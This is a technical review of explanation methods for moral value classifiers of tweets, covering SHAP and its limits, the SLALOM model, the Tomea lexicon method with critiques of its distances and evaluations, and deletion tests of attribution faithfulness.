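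Irony causes a similar problem. In "What a loyal friend, selling my letters to the press", the word "loyal" strengthens an accusation of betrayal, but only in combination with the second half of the sentence. A tweet can also report a moral judgement without making it. The writer of "They call her a traitor for reporting the fraud" is probably defending her, and a single score for "traitor" doesn't show whether the classifier took "they call her" into account. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a related effect in film reviews, where third-person praise counted for less. In a sentence about an actor's "terrific effort", the interaction was −.545 as a fraction of the total change.

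It is even harder for SHAP to show whether a classifier responds to who did what to whom. "The soldiers obeyed the general" describes respect for authority, while "The general obeyed the soldiers" uses the same words in a different order and suggests that authority has broken down. SHAP removes words but never moves them, so none of the coalitions for one sentence tests whether the classifier responds to the order. Interaction indices use the same coalitions and have the same gap. An auditor has to run both sentences through the classifier and compare the scores.

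### The non-additivity result for transformers

A critic of SHAP could accept all this and still hope that real moral classifiers are nearly additive, unlike the invented one. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that a transformer cannot be. In an additive model of a text with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the log odds of the label are

*F*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ)

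where *b* is a constant and the weight *w*ᵢ of a token may depend on its position. According to their proposition, no single-layer transformer can match such a model on every text up to a maximum length of two or more tokens, if any token has a non-zero weight at the second position or later. The proof uses texts that repeat one token:

1. Choose a token, say "betrayed", whose weight at some position *j* ≥ 2 is not zero. Consider a text that consists of *k* copies of it.
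2. Without position information, all copies have the same vector. Attention weights sum to 1, so each copy gets 1/*k*.
3. The weighted average of *k* identical vectors is that same vector, whatever *k* is.
4. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input for one copy as for ten, and returns the same log odds.
5. An additive model must give *j* copies a different score from *j* − 1 copies, because the last copy adds *w*ⱼ. No transformer of this kind can do both.

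Leemann and colleagues extend the proof to several attention heads and layers. The copies still have identical vectors after the first layer, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

The assumption that the model has no position information is more serious, because BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to every token. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the attention layer's softmax for every possible text, and that the number of texts grows exponentially with length, far beyond what the network can represent. This reply seems weak, because a sum is an average multiplied by the number of tokens. The network would only need to work out the text's length, not store a separate answer for each text. Their analysis also treats BERT's special start token as an ordinary token. That token precedes every text, so even a text that repeats a single word contains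 a different token, whose share of the attention can shrink as the word is repeated more times.

The proposition has two further limits when applied to SHAP. It concerns one set of weights for all texts, whereas SHAP computes new attributions for each text. Its proof also compares texts of different lengths, but if SHAP replaces each removed word with a mask token, every coalition has the same length. A transformer that gave all tokens equal attention could then be perfectly additive over the coalitions, because it would always divide by the same number of tokens. The proof applies more directly to explanations that delete words.

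The evidence against additivity in real models thus comes from experiments. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "movie". The sum of the weights determined the log odds of a positive label. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these data, with position vectors included, and tested them on texts containing only repeated copies of "perfect". The score of a simple fully connected network rose with each copy, roughly as it should, but the transformers' scores stayed almost constant.

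An additive model with no constant term can't match all the scores that a four-layer BERT gave to short inputs made of "perfect" and "worst". BERT scored "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5 each, "worst" at −2.6 and "worst worst" at −2.5. To match the two "perfect" scores, the additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 when it is the second word, so it would score "worst perfect" at −2.6, the same as "worst" alone. BERT scored it at 0.0, about the average of the two words' scores.

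Strings of one repeated word are unusual inputs, and a model might treat them oddly for that reason alone. So Leemann and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the transformers' scores for 10,000 new texts of the same kind as the training data. The mean squared error for a 12-layer BERT was .45, even though the data followed a linear rule.

### SLALOM

Their alternative is the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers. The value *v* is the log odds that the token produces on its own. The importance *s* determines how much the token counts when others are present:

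*F*(*t*) = Σᵢ αᵢ *v*(*t*ᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(*s*(*t*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*t*ⱼ))

The weights α sum to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the values. With equal importances and values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst", SLALOM gives "worst perfect" a score of −0.05, close to BERT's 0.0. Repeating a word leaves its score unchanged, as in the proof. On the 10,000 texts, SLALOM had a mean squared error of .19 for the 12-layer BERT, compared with .45 for the linear model. Across all the transformers and depths tested, it reduced the error by 11% to 72%.

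Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to a single text in two ways. SLALOM-eff runs the classifier on random pairs of the text's tokens, so each run takes little compute. SLALOM-fidel runs it on copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted. To measure fidelity, they removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the classifier's output. The mean squared error of SLALOM-fidel was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation. Kernel SHAP and LIME did no better than relevance propagation.

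Part of this advantage may come from the choice of samples. SLALOM-fidel is fitted to lightly edited texts, much like those in the test, whereas Kernel SHAP is also fitted to fragments with most words missing. Comparing SLALOM-fidel with a linear model fitted to the same texts would show how much of the advantage comes from SLALOM's form.

SHAP did much better when only the order of the tokens mattered. The table shows how far the score fell, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, as Leemann and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked tokens one by one. A larger drop is better. For this test they converted SLALOM's two numbers per token into one. The last column gives the time per text with 5,000 samples.

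| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | .868 | .854 | 11.6 |
| LIME | .731 | .663 | 3.9 |
| SLALOM-fidel | .866 | .687 | 3.8 |
| SLALOM-eff | .852 | .801 | 2.0 |

LIME's low averages are mostly due to GPT-2. On BERT, LIME reached .875 for film reviews, nearly the same as SHAP's .881. The result for SLALOM-fidel on Yelp is more surprising, since this method made the best predictions for random deletions but was much worse than SHAP at finding the tokens that matter most.

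SLALOM also has trouble with the phrases that make moral labels difficult. Its score is a weighted average of word values, so it can't fall outside the range of those values. In the running example, "betrayed" alone has log odds of .41 and "friends" alone −2.20, so SLALOM cannot give "betrayed friends" its actual 1.39 while matching the single words. It also cannot give "never betrayed" a high loyalty score if both words score low alone. SLALOM ignores word order, so swapping the soldiers and the general doesn't change the score. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

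### Which uses of SHAP survive

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the Shapley value does not assume an additive classifier. The formula takes any rule that assigns a score to each coalition, and Eggen and colleagues note that such a rule and a finite set of players completely define the game. The invented classifier is far from additive, but −.233 is still exactly the average contribution of "never". Leemann and colleagues' objection depends on the further premise that removing a word should lower the score by that word's attribution. They recognise that SHAP need not be an explicit surrogate (a simpler model that stands in for the classifier) and that reading it as one is an interpretation.

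The reply is a better defense of the Shapley value than of SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee presented their explanation model as such a stand-in. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that Shapley values match our intuitions about importance in additive models but are conceptually limited elsewhere, even when the features are independent, so a well-defined average can still be the wrong number for a given purpose.

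The average is enough for some purposes. SHAP values divide the difference between a text's score and the base value among its words. If a word's exact SHAP value is not zero, the word changes the score in at least one coalition, because an average of zeros would be zero. A nonzero exact value for "Baltimore" therefore shows that the classifier responds to the word in some context. The deletion results also support using SHAP values to rank words for closer inspection.

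Other common readings of SHAP values are also wrong. The writer of a tweet cannot use a word's SHAP value to predict what will happen if they drop the word, and the classifier may still use a word whose value is zero. SHAP also does not reliably recover how words relate to labels in the training data. For the texts that repeated "perfect", whose true weight was 1.5, SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The error came more from the transformers than from SHAP, because the transformers had not learned the rule, but the values would still mislead a researcher who used them to study moral language.

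Auditors can check how well a given additive explanation fits the classifier's scores. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) recommends such a check before any interpretation. In its study of automated essay scoring, a simpler model reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variance in a transformer's scores, and the SHAP patterns describe only that part. For a tweet, the auditor can compare the sums of SHAP values with the classifier's scores on a fresh sample of coalitions. In "never betrayed friends", the SHAP values account for 65% of the variance across the eight coalitions, and adding the three pairwise interactions raises this to 99.7%. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes a related measure for each feature, the Shapley residual, but treats its exact calculation as too computationally demanding for language models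 and uses pairwise interactions instead. If the fit is poor and the question concerns one particular edit, the auditor can answer it directly by running the classifier on the edited text.

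## Building moral lexicons from SHAP values

A SHAP value describes one word in one tweet, but an auditor usually wants to know how a classifier treats a word across a whole collection. Liscio and colleagues add up each word's SHAP values to build moral lexicons, which give each word a weight for one moral label in one domain. Their method, Tomea, uses these lexicons to measure how differently two classifiers treat moral language.

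### From tweets to a word list

Tomea starts with a classifier and the tweets from its training domain:

1. Run SHAP on every tweet, which gives each word a value for each moral label.
2. Replace each word with its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "traitors" becomes "traitor". Words without a known lemma stay as they are.
3. For each label, add up all the values of the same lemma over the dataset.
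4. Turn each sum into a z-score by subtracting the mean of all sums in the lexicon and dividing by their standard deviation.

Suppose "traitor" has SHAP values for betrayal of .40 and .35 in two tweets, and "traitors" has .25 in a third. The values for the lemma "traitor" sum to 1.00. If the sums in the lexicon have a mean of .01 and a standard deviation of .05, the lemma's z-score is 19.8.

Liscio and colleagues justify the addition in step 3 on the grounds that SHAP is additive. Because of local accuracy, the sums in a lexicon add up to the total, over all tweets, of the label score minus the base value. Each word's sum is its share of that total.

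Liscio and colleagues describe SHAP as trying every combination of the words in a tweet. This can't be literally true of most tweets, because all the lexicons together took only 70 hours of processor time, or about seven seconds per tweet. The values are probably estimates from Partition SHAP or a similar method. The paper gives the version of the SHAP library (0.40.0), but not the mask, the number of model runs, or whether the values explain probabilities or log odds. The instructions in enricoliscio's repository *Tomea* list the same script for computing SHAP values and for grouping words by lemma, which is probably a slip, so anyone who reruns the code should check the order of the scripts.

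### The two distances

The m-distance compares the lexicons of one label in two domains, *A* and *B*. It uses only the *n* words that occur in both:

m-distance = (1/*n*) × √( Σ_w [ *z*_A(*w*) − *z*_B(*w*) ]² )

The square root is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of z-scores. Liscio and colleagues divide it by *n* so that domains that share many words count as closer.

The d-distance combines the m-distances of all ten labels into one number for the pair of domains:

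d-distance = √( Σₖ m-distanceₖ² )

The m-distances between All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, multiplied by 100 for readability, range from 1.10 for purity to 1.85 for subversion. Their squares add up to about 21.6, and the square root of that sum is the d-distance, 4.64.

### Seven classifiers and 70 lexicons

Liscio and colleagues trained one BERT classifier for each of the seven domains in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. Before training, they removed web addresses and user names, corrected spelling, expanded contractions and turned emojis into words. Each classifier gave one lexicon for each of the ten moral labels, for a total of 70. Each of the 21 pairs of domains had one m-distance per label and one d-distance, for totals of 210 and 21.

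All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter are among the closest pairs, but the presidential election and Hurricane Sandy are slightly closer, at 4.62. Black Lives Matter is far from the Baltimore protests (6.23), although both concern protests against police violence. Liscio and colleagues suspect that the Baltimore and hate-speech lexicons are of low quality because few tweets in those datasets have moral labels.

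The table shows some of the words they picked out, with z-scores.

| Word | Label | One domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | fairness | 21.9 (All Lives Matter) | 27.7 (Black Lives Matter) |
| fraudulent | cheating | 22.6 (All Lives Matter) | 16.0 (Black Lives Matter) |
| treason | betrayal | 2.6 (All Lives Matter) | 24.6 (Black Lives Matter) |
| brotherhood | purity | 26.9 (All Lives Matter) | 8.3 (Black Lives Matter) |
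| embarrassing | degradation | −0.1 (Hurricane Sandy) | 27.2 (Baltimore protests) |

A word can also count towards different labels in different domains. "Looting" has a z-score of 3.5 for harm in All Lives Matter and 6.4 for cheating in the election tweets. Liscio and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the domain affects a word's moral meaning, though they caution that they looked at only a few examples.

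For subversion, "overthrow" and "mayhem" rank high in All Lives Matter, while "encourage" and "defiance" rank high in Black Lives Matter. Liscio and colleagues conclude that subversion is negative in the first domain and encouraged in the second. But the All Lives Matter tweet they quote for "mayhem" fits this poorly. Its writer, a self-described "proponent of civil disobedience", rejects violence, so the subversion label may well come from the part of the tweet that approves of breaking the law. A word list can't show which part the label came from, or whether the writer approves of subversion.

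The lexicons also mix training tweets with new ones, because Tomea runs SHAP on every tweet in the domain, including the 90% used in the classifier's last stage of training. A classifier may have memorised an unusual word from a single training tweet, and that word would then get a high SHAP value that is a poor guide to how the classifier treats new tweets.

### Frequency and strength

The findings about words depend heavily on step 3. A word's summed SHAP value depends on both how strongly the classifier responds to it and how often it occurs. A word that adds .02 in each of 200 tweets gets a sum of 4, while a word that adds .50 in each of four tweets gets a sum of 2.

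This could account for the whole difference between the two z-scores for "treason". Liscio and colleagues do not report word counts, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the word adds .30 to the betrayal score wherever it occurs, and that it occurs in two All Lives Matter tweets and 20 Black Lives Matter tweets. The sums are .60 and 6.00. If both lexicons have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of .25, the z-scores are 2.4 and 24, close to the published 2.6 and 24.6, even though both classifiers respond to the word equally. A gap in frequency is likely, because the corpus has 40 betrayal tweets for All Lives Matter and 169 for Black Lives Matter.

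Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) describe the same problem for other kinds of text in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. A common word like "the" can collect enough small random scores to reach a high total. Dividing the total by the number of occurrences creates the opposite problem, since a word that occurs only once can then rank first. The table shows both effects for four invented words.

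| Word's attributions | Sum | Mean | Mean size, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| .02 in each of 200 tweets | 4.0 | .02 | .02 |
| .50 in each of 4 tweets | 2.0 | .50 | .50 |
| .60 in a single tweet | 0.6 | .60 | .60 |
| .40 in 10 tweets, −.40 in 10 others | 0 | 0 | .40 |

The last row shows a word whose effect depends on its context, such as "loyal", which might have opposite effects in sincere and ironic tweets. Tomea would give it a sum of zero. *TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing language models by topic, adds up absolute values instead, which would keep this word on the list but lose the direction of its effect. It also lets the user choose how to weight each word, and one option removes the influence of frequency.

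Mor and colleagues propose a correction for frequent words. They work with anchors instead of SHAP values. A word is an anchor in a text if the classifier usually keeps its decision when other words change at random and this word stays. Their score for a word is

*q*(*w*) = (1/α) × *a*(*w*) − (1/α − 1) × *b*(*w*)

where *a*(*w*) is the word's share of all anchors for the class, *b*(*w*) is its share of all other word occurrences, and α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. Take α = .5, which makes the score twice the first share minus the second. If "the" makes up 5% of the anchors and 6% of the other words, it scores .04. If "traitor" makes up 3% of the anchors and almost none of the other words, it scores about .06 and ranks higher, although "the" is an anchor more often.

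SHAP values have no built-in division into anchors and other words, so an auditor would have to set a threshold before using this formula. It seems simpler to report three numbers for each word: its mean attribution, the number of tweets used to calculate that mean, and how much the attribution varies between them. Requiring a minimum number of tweets keeps words that appear in very few of them from topping the list. A reader could then tell whether "treason" has a weaker attribution in All Lives Matter or only appears less often.

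Averaging over a larger corpus reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias built into the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measures such biases by recording which kind of word, and which position in the text, each method ranks first, then comparing the distributions across methods and across ten copies of a model trained with different random seeds. For example, if a method tends to rank the first word of a text highest, adding up its scores over 5,000 tweets will favour words that often open tweets.

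### What the distances reward

The formulas introduce further problems. Liscio and colleagues do not report the calculations below, which use only their formulas and published tables.

A Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the number of words, so dividing it by the number of words gives a value that shrinks as the shared vocabulary grows. If every word's score differs by 1 between two lexicons, the m-distance is .032 with 1,000 shared words and .016 with 4,000. Dividing by √*n* would give 1 in both cases.

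The same effect appears with realistic lexicons. If the shared words have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, and their z-scores correlate at *r*, then

m-distance = √( 2(1 − *r*) / *n* )

At a correlation of .70, the m-distance, multiplied by 100, is 1.73 for 2,000 shared words and 1.22 for 4,000. That difference is most of the width of the range for All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, 1.10 to 1.85. Comparisons between labels within one pair of domains are unaffected because all ten labels use the same words, so subversion does differ more than purity there by this measure. When different pairs are compared, a small distance may only mean that the two sets of tweets share many words. Reporting *r* itself would avoid this problem.

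The z-scores also don't show how much a classifier has learned, because multiplying every value in a lexicon by 100 leaves its z-scores unchanged. In the copy of the corpus that Liscio and colleagues used, only four hate-speech tweets have the fairness label, compared with 522 Black Lives Matter tweets. The hate-speech classifier probably gives fairness a score near zero for almost any text, so the SHAP values in its fairness lexicon differ very little from word to word. Step 4 nevertheless rescales them to have the same spread as those in the Black Lives Matter lexicon.

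A few words can dominate the distance because the formula squares each difference. The z-scores of "treason" differ by 22, which adds 484 to the sum of squares. Liscio and colleagues say only that the shared vocabulary is in the thousands. If All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter share 3,000 words, their m-distance of 1.34 for betrayal corresponds to a sum of squares of about 1,616, and "treason" alone accounts for 30% of it. Under the same assumption, "brotherhood" accounts for 32% of the sum for purity. The effect of frequency on a single word can therefore change the distance noticeably.

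The distances also lack a reference point. Liscio and colleagues expect a nonzero d-distance even between two collections of tweets about the same topic. An auditor could estimate this baseline by splitting the Black Lives Matter tweets in half, training a classifier on each half and comparing the lexicons. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether 4.64 is a large distance or about what two classifiers for the same domain would produce.

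### The crowd study

Liscio and colleagues tested the m-distances against human judgement. They showed crowd workers three plots for the same label, each with the ten highest-ranked words of one domain in bubbles scaled by their weight. The workers rated on a six-point scale whether domain *A* was more similar to *B* or to *C*. Three people judged each of the 1,050 comparisons, which covered 105 combinations of domains for each of the ten labels. Of the 186 people who completed the task, 159 passed the control questions, in which two of the three plots were identical. Their answers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of .66.

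To compare the answers with Tomea, Liscio and colleagues subtracted the m-distance between *A* and *C* from the m-distance between *A* and *B*, and computed the rank correlation between this difference and the average human answer. The mean correlation was .40, and it varied widely between labels:

| Foundation | Virtue label | Vice label |
|---|---|---|
| Care / harm | .34 | .57 |
| Fairness / cheating | .74 | .23 |
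| Loyalty / betrayal | .52 | .63 |
| Authority / subversion | .20 | .51 |
| Purity / degradation | −.05 | .35 |

The number of tweets with a label explains little of this, since its correlation with these results is only .24. Liscio and colleagues suggest that some labels are harder to recognise in text, or are expressed more similarly across domains.

A moderate correlation is reasonable, because the workers saw ten words while the m-distance uses thousands. But the workers' judgments and the m-distance are both based on the same lexicons. The workers never saw a tweet or a prediction, so they could not notice a word that SHAP had wrongly put on the list. If SHAP had given "treason" far too high a value in Black Lives Matter, the m-distance would have grown, the word would have appeared in a large bubble, and the workers would probably have agreed with Tomea that the domains differ.

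The hate-speech domain shows that agreement between the workers and the formula depends little on the quality of a lexicon. Its correlation of .50 is the highest of the seven domains, and it reaches .80 for fairness, a label with only four tweets. The workers and the formula agreed about which other domains the fairness lexicon resembled, although the classifier had almost no examples from which to learn that label.

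### The out-of-domain test

The other evaluation tested the d-distances. If two domains express morality in similar ways, a classifier trained on one should work well on the other. Liscio and colleagues ran each of the seven classifiers on the other six domains and found that classifiers generally did better on domains that Tomea placed closer to their own. The rank correlation between the d-distance and the macro F1 score (the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels) was −.79. When calculated separately for each classifier, the correlation was negative for five and positive for two, those trained on the Baltimore protests (.43) and hate speech (.31). They attribute the two exceptions to unbalanced labels and poor classifiers.

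However, the appendix on training shows that the test domains were not new to the classifiers, since each classifier learned from the other six domains before its own. *Tomea* by Liscio, Araque and colleagues, a short summary of the study, leaves out this first stage, so its readers would assume the classifiers were tested on unfamiliar domains.

The test is better described as a measure of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training. An earlier study by the same group, *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022), trained BERT in the same order on the same corpus and interpreted the scores on the earlier domains this way. Its classifiers had an average macro F1 of .549 on the earlier domains. Classifiers trained on only one domain reached .307 on the other six, and the one trained only on hate speech reached .051, slightly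 less than it would have scored by labeling every tweet nonmoral. In the Tomea study, the hate-speech classifier has an F1 of .645 on the Black Lives Matter tweets. Most of this must come from the Black Lives Matter tweets in its first stage of training.

The table collects the published scores for each domain. The last column is a new calculation from the published distances and scores. For each test domain, it compares the six classifiers from other domains.

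| Domain | F1 of its own classifier on held-out tweets | Best F1 of another domain's classifier | Correlation for its classifier on six domains | Correlation for six classifiers on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | .703 | .740 | −1.00 | −.94 |
| Baltimore protests | .321 | .562 | .43 | −.77 |
| Black Lives Matter | .853 | .880 | −.89 | −.49 |
| Hate speech | .087 | .128 | .31 | −.03 |
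| 2016 election | .648 | .755 | −.71 | −.83 |
| #MeToo | .623 | .677 | −.83 | −.94 |
| Hurricane Sandy | .539 | .723 | −.54 | −.94 |

In every domain, the best classifier from another domain beats the domain's own classifier. This would be very odd in a real test on unfamiliar topics. The likely reason is that the other domains' classifiers were tested on tweets they had already seen in training, while each domain's own classifier was tested on tweets held out from its last stage of training.

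The last column partly supports Tomea. With the test domain fixed, none of the correlations is positive, though the one for hate speech is close to zero. The positive values in the published grouping seem to arise because some domains are easier to label than others. Every classifier scores between .107 and .128 on hate speech and at least .645 on Black Lives Matter, regardless of its distance from either domain. The Baltimore classifier does best on Black Lives Matter, one of the domains furthest from its own, which is enough to reverse the sign of its correlation.

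Recalculating from the published tables gives the same overall correlation of −.79, but leaving out the Baltimore and hate-speech domains weakens it to −.31. With only 20 scores left, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. So the d-distance mainly separates two domains with few moral labels from the other five, which an auditor could do by counting labels, without SHAP. A fair test would be to train each classifier on only one domain and check whether the d-distance predicts the scores better than label counts or the size of the shared vocabulary do.

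The training order also affects the lexicons. All seven classifiers learned from all seven domains, so they probably resemble each other more than separately trained classifiers would. Their SHAP values are also computed on different tweets. A difference between two lexicons can therefore come from the classifiers or the tweets, and Tomea does not separate these causes. Computing SHAP values for both classifiers on the same tweets would separate them and meet the condition under which SHAP's consistency property applies.

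Like the crowd study, this test does not measure how faithful the SHAP values are. A lexicon of simple word counts for each label might correlate with the F1 scores just as well, since it would also reflect how the datasets differ. Mor and colleagues test word lists more directly by deleting the listed words from every text that the classifier assigned to the class and measuring how far the probability of the class falls. Liscio and colleagues released their seven trained classifiers in December 2023, so other researchers could run this test on Tomea's lexicons.

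### Other studies of moral classifiers

Tomea had a small forerunner at Delft University of Technology in 2021. In *Evaluating interpretability of state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values*, Constantinescu, Liscio and Murukannaiah trained three kinds of classifier on the same Twitter corpus and explained their predictions with LIME instead of SHAP. BERT had a macro F1 of .67, and FastText, a much faster and simpler model, had .57. An LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text word by word, had .50.

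Constantinescu and colleagues examined sentences that contained frequent words for each label. For "we stand against all forms of injustice", only BERT correctly predicted fairness. The other two models predicted cheating, apparently because of the word "injustice". The LSTM tended to tie each word to one label and always treated "traitor" as a sign of degradation, even in tweets labelled betrayal. These observations come from a few chosen sentences, so they don't show how often each model handles negation correctly. The researchers also report deleting stop words, very common words that many language tools discard, before training. Standard lists of stop words include "against" and "not", so it is unclear how much BERT could have learned about negation from these tweets.

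They also tested a LIME attribution by removing a word from a tweet. BERT gave the tweet a loyalty probability of .86, and LIME gave the word "unification" a weight of .41, so they expected a probability of .45 without the word. After the removal, BERT predicted care and nonmoral instead of loyalty, and the word "prejudice", which had counted towards loyalty, now counted towards care. The SHAP values for "never betrayed friends" also differed from the effect of an edit.

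Constantinescu and colleagues judged BERT the most interpretable model and FastText the least, partly because LIME highlighted words like "who" and "the" for FastText. They were judging plausibility, since FastText may really have relied on such words.

Later studies give an auditor little to compare with Tomea. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) applied SHAP to moral texts, but its classifier, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), did not assign moral labels. It predicted whether a human or a language model had written a moral justification, which of the two participants believed had written it, and whether they agreed with it. The study ranked words by their mean absolute SHAP value. "Appropriate" was a strong sign of machine-written text, and "murder" predicted agreement, probably because it often appeared in statements few would reject, such as that murdering innocent people is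 always wrong.

Other researchers have trained the classifier itself to identify the words that support a label. Fu and Rizoiu trained CHARM to give each token a probability of being part of the rationale. They average these probabilities over the pieces of each word and highlight words that score above .5. In one example, CHARM marks "Sandy victims" and their need for "attention and resources", and correctly predicts the care foundation. Fu and Rizoiu chose examples in which a version without rationale training misses at least one correct foundation, so the examples illustrate the method but don't test it.

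Researchers also continue to build moral lexicons by other means. Three of Tomea's authors and a colleague created *LML* (2024), a lexicon for liberty as a further moral foundation, using word embeddings among other methods. For MoVa, Chen and colleagues trained a weight for each word in an existing moral dictionary. Auditors can read these weights directly, without masks or samples, but the weights describe the lexicon model, not a fine-tuned transformer. For authority, "respect" has the highest weight (.326), followed by "police" (.197), "obey" (.167) and "president" (.109). An auditor would still have to find out whether "police" and "president" express respect for authority or only name the topics of texts that people labeled as authority.

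## Deletion tests and disagreement between attribution methods

Neither of Tomea's evaluations checked whether the words in its lexicons affect the classifier. The usual check is a deletion test, in which researchers remove the words with the highest attributions, run the classifier again, and measure how far the label score falls. They also use these tests to compare SHAP with other attribution methods.

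### What the tests measure

Two measures apply to a single text. Let *R* be the top-ranked words, *x* \ *R* the text without them, and *f* the label score:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* \ *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R*)

An explanation is better if its comprehensiveness is high, meaning the score falls when its words are removed, and its sufficiency is low, meaning those words alone keep the score up.

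SHAP ranks "betrayed" first in "never betrayed friends". Removing it lowers the betrayal probability from .30 to .10, so comprehensiveness is .20, two thirds of the original score. Keeping only "betrayed" raises the probability to .60, so sufficiency is .30 − .60 = −.30. The value is negative because the one-word explanation leaves out "never", which lowers the score. Under the usual rule that lower sufficiency is better, this explanation still rates above one that reproduces the original score, which would have a sufficiency of 0. A clearly negative sufficiency is therefore a reason to look for missing counter-evidence.

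Two more measures cover a test set of *N* texts. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, define them as

AOPC(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ỹ*ᵢ)

LOdds(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ log(*ỹ*ᵢ / *y*ᵢ)

where *y*ᵢ is the probability of the class for text *i* and *ỹ*ᵢ is the probability after deleting the top *k* percent of tokens. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". At a single *k* it is the average comprehensiveness, and the area comes from repeating the calculation for *k* from 10 to 90. LOdds is short for log odds, although the formula takes the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Deleting "betrayed" gives log(.10/.30) = −1.10, while the actual log odds fall by 1.35. Lower values are better.

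LOdds treats a drop from .02 to .01 like a drop from .80 to .40, since both halve the probability. AOPC gives .01 for the first and .40 for the second. This matters for rare labels such as betrayal, because tweets that the classifier would never label as betrayal could determine the LOdds result.

Tests also differ in how they treat words that lower the score. Ranked by absolute value, the leave-one-out scores put "never" (−.50) ahead of "betrayed" (.20), whereas SHAP puts "betrayed" first. Deleting "never" raises the probability to .80, so leave-one-out gets a comprehensiveness of −.50, compared with .20 for SHAP. *Application of Integrated Gradients Explainability to Sociopsychological Semantic Markers* (Aghababaei, 2025) uses the absolute change instead, which would be .50 for "never" and .20 for "betrayed", so leave-one-out would score higher. Eggen and colleagues rank tokens by absolute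 attribution but keep the sign of the change, so a method can score lower for correctly ranking a negation high.

### The same masks in the explanation and the test

If a test deletes one word, no method can beat leave-one-out with the same removal method, because leave-one-out measures the drop in score from removing each word and ranks the largest drop first. SHAP has a weaker form of this advantage, because it uses scores for texts much like those in the test. Eggen and colleagues, for example, replace missing words with a mask token both when they compute exact Shapley values and in their deletion test. A good result then shows that the attributions predict the effect of the mask, but not that the mask is a good substitute for a missing word. The test also puts methods that never used the mask at a disadvantage.

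The running example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose again that putting "…" in the gaps raises the scores of "friends" and "never friends" from .10 to .40. The table gives the comprehensiveness of each one-word explanation.

| Word removed | Original removal method | With "…" in the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| never | −.50 | −.50 |
| betrayed | .20 | −.10 |
| friends | .10 | .10 |

The first test favours a method that ranks "betrayed" highest, and the second favours one that ranks "friends" highest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on what replaces the removed features. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image classifiers, therefore evaluates methods with two kinds of replacement.

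Some methods use deletion tests to construct their explanations. Contrast-CAT, the method of Han and colleagues, compares a text's internal activations with those of 30 reference texts per class to produce many candidate explanations. It runs a deletion test on each candidate and averages those that score at least one standard deviation above the mean. Han and colleagues report that its AOPC is on average 1.30 times that of the best competitor. Some of this lead probably comes from the selection step. The comparison doesn't include SHAP or LIME.

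The scale of the scores can favour a method in the same way. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied Kernel SHAP to models that return a probability for each answer without generating text. Computing the attributions in log odds made them more faithful when faithfulness was also measured in log odds. An auditor who tests only in log odds would therefore favour the attributions computed that way.

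Deletion tests also have the problem of unnatural inputs. If half of a tweet is masked, the score may fall because the text looks strange, regardless of which words are missing. Masking the same number of words at random is a useful comparison because it damages the text equally. A method called Remove and Retrain retrains the classifier on texts without the top-ranked features, but the retrained model is not the one being audited.

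*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) replaces deletion with steering, which changes the strength of a feature inside the network. The features are internal patterns, rather than words, found by a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Across 116 of these features, the size of the SHAP values correlated with the size of the steering effect at .26 for a linear model and .28 for a small neural network. The correlations for direction were −.05 and −.16, neither distinguishable from zero. These results may not carry over to words, but they are a reason not to rely on a test that uses the same masks as SHAP.

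### How SHAP ranks on text

Eggen and colleagues compared SHAP with attention-based methods on three BERT classifiers. Two classified the sentiment of film reviews, as single sentences (SST-2) or at full length (IMDb), and the third sorted news by topic (AG News). The raw attention method scores each token by the attention weight that BERT's special start token gives it. Grad-SAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the output, and keeps only positive gradients. Eggen and colleagues' own attention-gradient method uses the same products but counts only attention from the start token.

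Each cell gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and then sufficiency, where lower is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | .219 / .149 | .178 / .179 | .163 / .160 |
| Attention-gradient method | .227 / .153 | .236 / .208 | .144 / .170 |
| Grad-SAM | .152 / .191 | .115 / .229 | .086 / .201 |
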